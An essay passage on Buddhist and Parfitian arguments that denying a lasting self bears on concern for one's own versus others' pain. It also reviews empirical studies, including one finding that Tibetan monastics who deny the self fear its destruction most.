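Parfit leaves you free to care most about yourself. Śāntideva, an Indian Buddhist monk of the eighth century, argued that without selves you have no reason to. He makes his case in the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a poem about becoming a bodhisattva, someone who seeks awakening for the sake of all beings. Suppose you say that you ignore other people's pain because it doesn't hurt you. Tomorrow's pain doesn't hurt you now either, he answers, yet you guard against it. You can't reply that you will be the one who feels it, because no lasting self will be there. Nor can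 you say that whoever has a pain should deal with it, because the hand protects the foot. He thinks that a series of mental states is no more a real thing than a queue is, so it can't own a pain. His argument amounts to this:

1. You have a reason to prevent your own pain.
2. Only a real owner could make that reason apply to your pain and not to other people's.
3. No pain has a real owner.
4. So you have the same reason to prevent everyone's pain.

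Someone who holds the Moderate Claim will reject step 2. King Milinda could agree with Nāgasena that his chariot is only conventionally real and still have more reason to mend its wheels than those of a stranger's chariot. Śāntideva could answer that we should give up even the conventional distinction between people, but a bodhisattva needs that distinction to know whom to help.

Step 1 may also fail. If you cared about your pain only because it was yours, and no pain is anyone's, you might conclude that you never had a reason to prevent any. Śāntideva replies that nobody disputes that we should prevent suffering, and that if we needn't prevent other people's, we needn't prevent our own. So the argument by itself shows only that we have no more reason to prevent our own pain than other people's. This leads to impartial concern if pain is bad whoever has it, and to indifference otherwise.

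Adams suspects that most of our concern about experiences comes from caring about the people who have them, and that it might fade if we lost interest in whole lives. That may be true of boredom or pride, but is much harder to believe of agony. Most people would want to stop an animal's agony without thinking about its life as a whole. Śāntideva's argument should therefore have some force for anyone who already thinks agony is bad in itself but attends mostly to her own.

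A universalist such as Zuboff reaches a similar conclusion by claiming that every pain has the same owner. If that is true, the girl's burn will be yours, and you have as much reason to prevent it as to prevent a burn in this life, even if you are completely selfish.

But universalism would also make it much easier to justify hurting one person to benefit others. Parfit mentions the suggestion that utilitarians must think of mankind as a single super-person or believe, like some Hindus, in one World Soul. He rejects this as an explanation of their view, and thinks it is clearly a mistake to ignore that we live different lives. If universalism is true, though, the happiness of a million people could compensate the man under torture, because he would be the one enjoying it, and the child could hardly complain when the younger brother benefits. Many people will see this as a reason to reject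 universalism. A universalist could reply that everyone who benefits would also suffer the torture, and that no one in agony is comforted by pleasures he can't remember or look forward to.

Universalism is also unlikely to persuade a selfish person. Zuboff holds that a pain is yours if it has the immediacy that every pain has for whoever feels it. A selfish person could reply that she never cared about pains merely because they were hers in that sense. She cares about what will happen in the life she is now living, and a new theory about the word "mine" gives her no reason to care about anything else.

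### What people do when they doubt that they will last

*Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* points out that it is an empirical question whether a less self-centred attitude would console anyone. Experiments with ordinary consumers suggest that beliefs about the self affect behaviour. In 2011 Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky reported that people who felt less connected to their future selves were more likely to take a smaller reward now than wait for a larger one. The same was true of people whom the researchers had led to expect more change in themselves. Bartels, Trevor Kvaran and Shaun Nichols later found that people who expected to change more gave more to others. The evidence on patience is mixed. Shane Frederick had earlier found no link between patience and how similar people expected to be to their future selves, and K.C. was patient even though he could not picture his future.

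In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) expected Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns to be less afraid of death and more generous than other people, because their tradition teaches that there is no lasting self. The researchers asked people in several countries how much they would be like their present selves in a week, a year and five years, and whether each of us has a core that stays the same throughout life. They also measured the fear of death with 31 statements, four of them about the destruction of the self or personality.

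Finally, they asked participants to imagine having six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could keep it or give it to a stranger, who would gain from one month to more than five years, depending on the case. The last column of the table gives the share who would keep it in every case.

| Group | Connectedness with future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) | Always keep the medicine |
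|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (non-religious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (non-religious) |
| Hindus in India | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Lay Tibetan Buddhists | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Tibetan monks and nuns | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |

The monks and nuns denied the self most firmly, feared its destruction most and were least willing to give up the medicine. Sixty of them answered the questions about the self, 300 the questions about death and 240 the question about medicine. The researchers also asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist should respond to the four statements about the destruction of the self, and their average answer was only 2.23.

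The result is narrower than it sounds, because across all 31 statements the monks and nuns were no more afraid than most other groups. It is also unclear how far their answers about the self expressed what they felt. All 60 of them answered zero when asked about their connection with themselves in five years, as though they were stating a doctrine. Also, 67% of the Hindus ticked "There is no self that stays the same across time anyway" as a reason not to fear death, although they strongly believed in an unchanging core as a group. But the monks and nuns can't have been reciting doctrine when they said they feared the destruction of the self, since their doctrine is that they shouldn't fear it.

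Nichols and colleagues rule out disbelief in an afterlife as the explanation, since the monks and nuns believed in life after death no less than the other religious groups. They suggest that memory keeps giving us a strong sense of having been the same person all our lives, whatever we believe. They quote the Tibetan saint Milarepa, whose account of his overwhelming grief at finding his mother's bones hardly seems to describe a bundle of passing states. A Christian or a Hindu can also expect the same soul to survive death, whereas a Buddhist monk may have lost that expectation while keeping the sense of self that makes death frightening.

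Tibetan Buddhists have their own explanation. They distinguish a belief in the self that comes from philosophy or religion, which argument can remove, from an innate belief, which only long meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators. Garfield (2014), in *Ego egoism and the impact of religion on ethical experience*, similarly reports that religion often has significant effects on people's attitudes, though not always the expected ones.

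Some researchers have tried to measure attitudes to death without asking people about them. *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* describes an experiment in which people see their own face or a stranger's with words that are about death or merely unpleasant. The brain normally reacts to an unexpected change in such pictures after about a quarter of a second. The researchers detected this reaction when words about death accompanied a stranger's face, but not when they accompanied the participant's own. They take this as a sign that the brain treats death as something that happens to other people.

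This sign was still present in long-term users of ayahuasca, a psychedelic drink. *Embracing change* nevertheless reports that such users deal with death differently from non-users, and that greater acceptance of impermanence helps to explain the difference. It also cites evidence that mindfulness training reduces self-reported fear of death. *Training the embodied self in its impermanence* reports brain signs of accepting death in meditators. That fits the Tibetan explanation, but meditation might make people calmer about death whatever they believed about the self.
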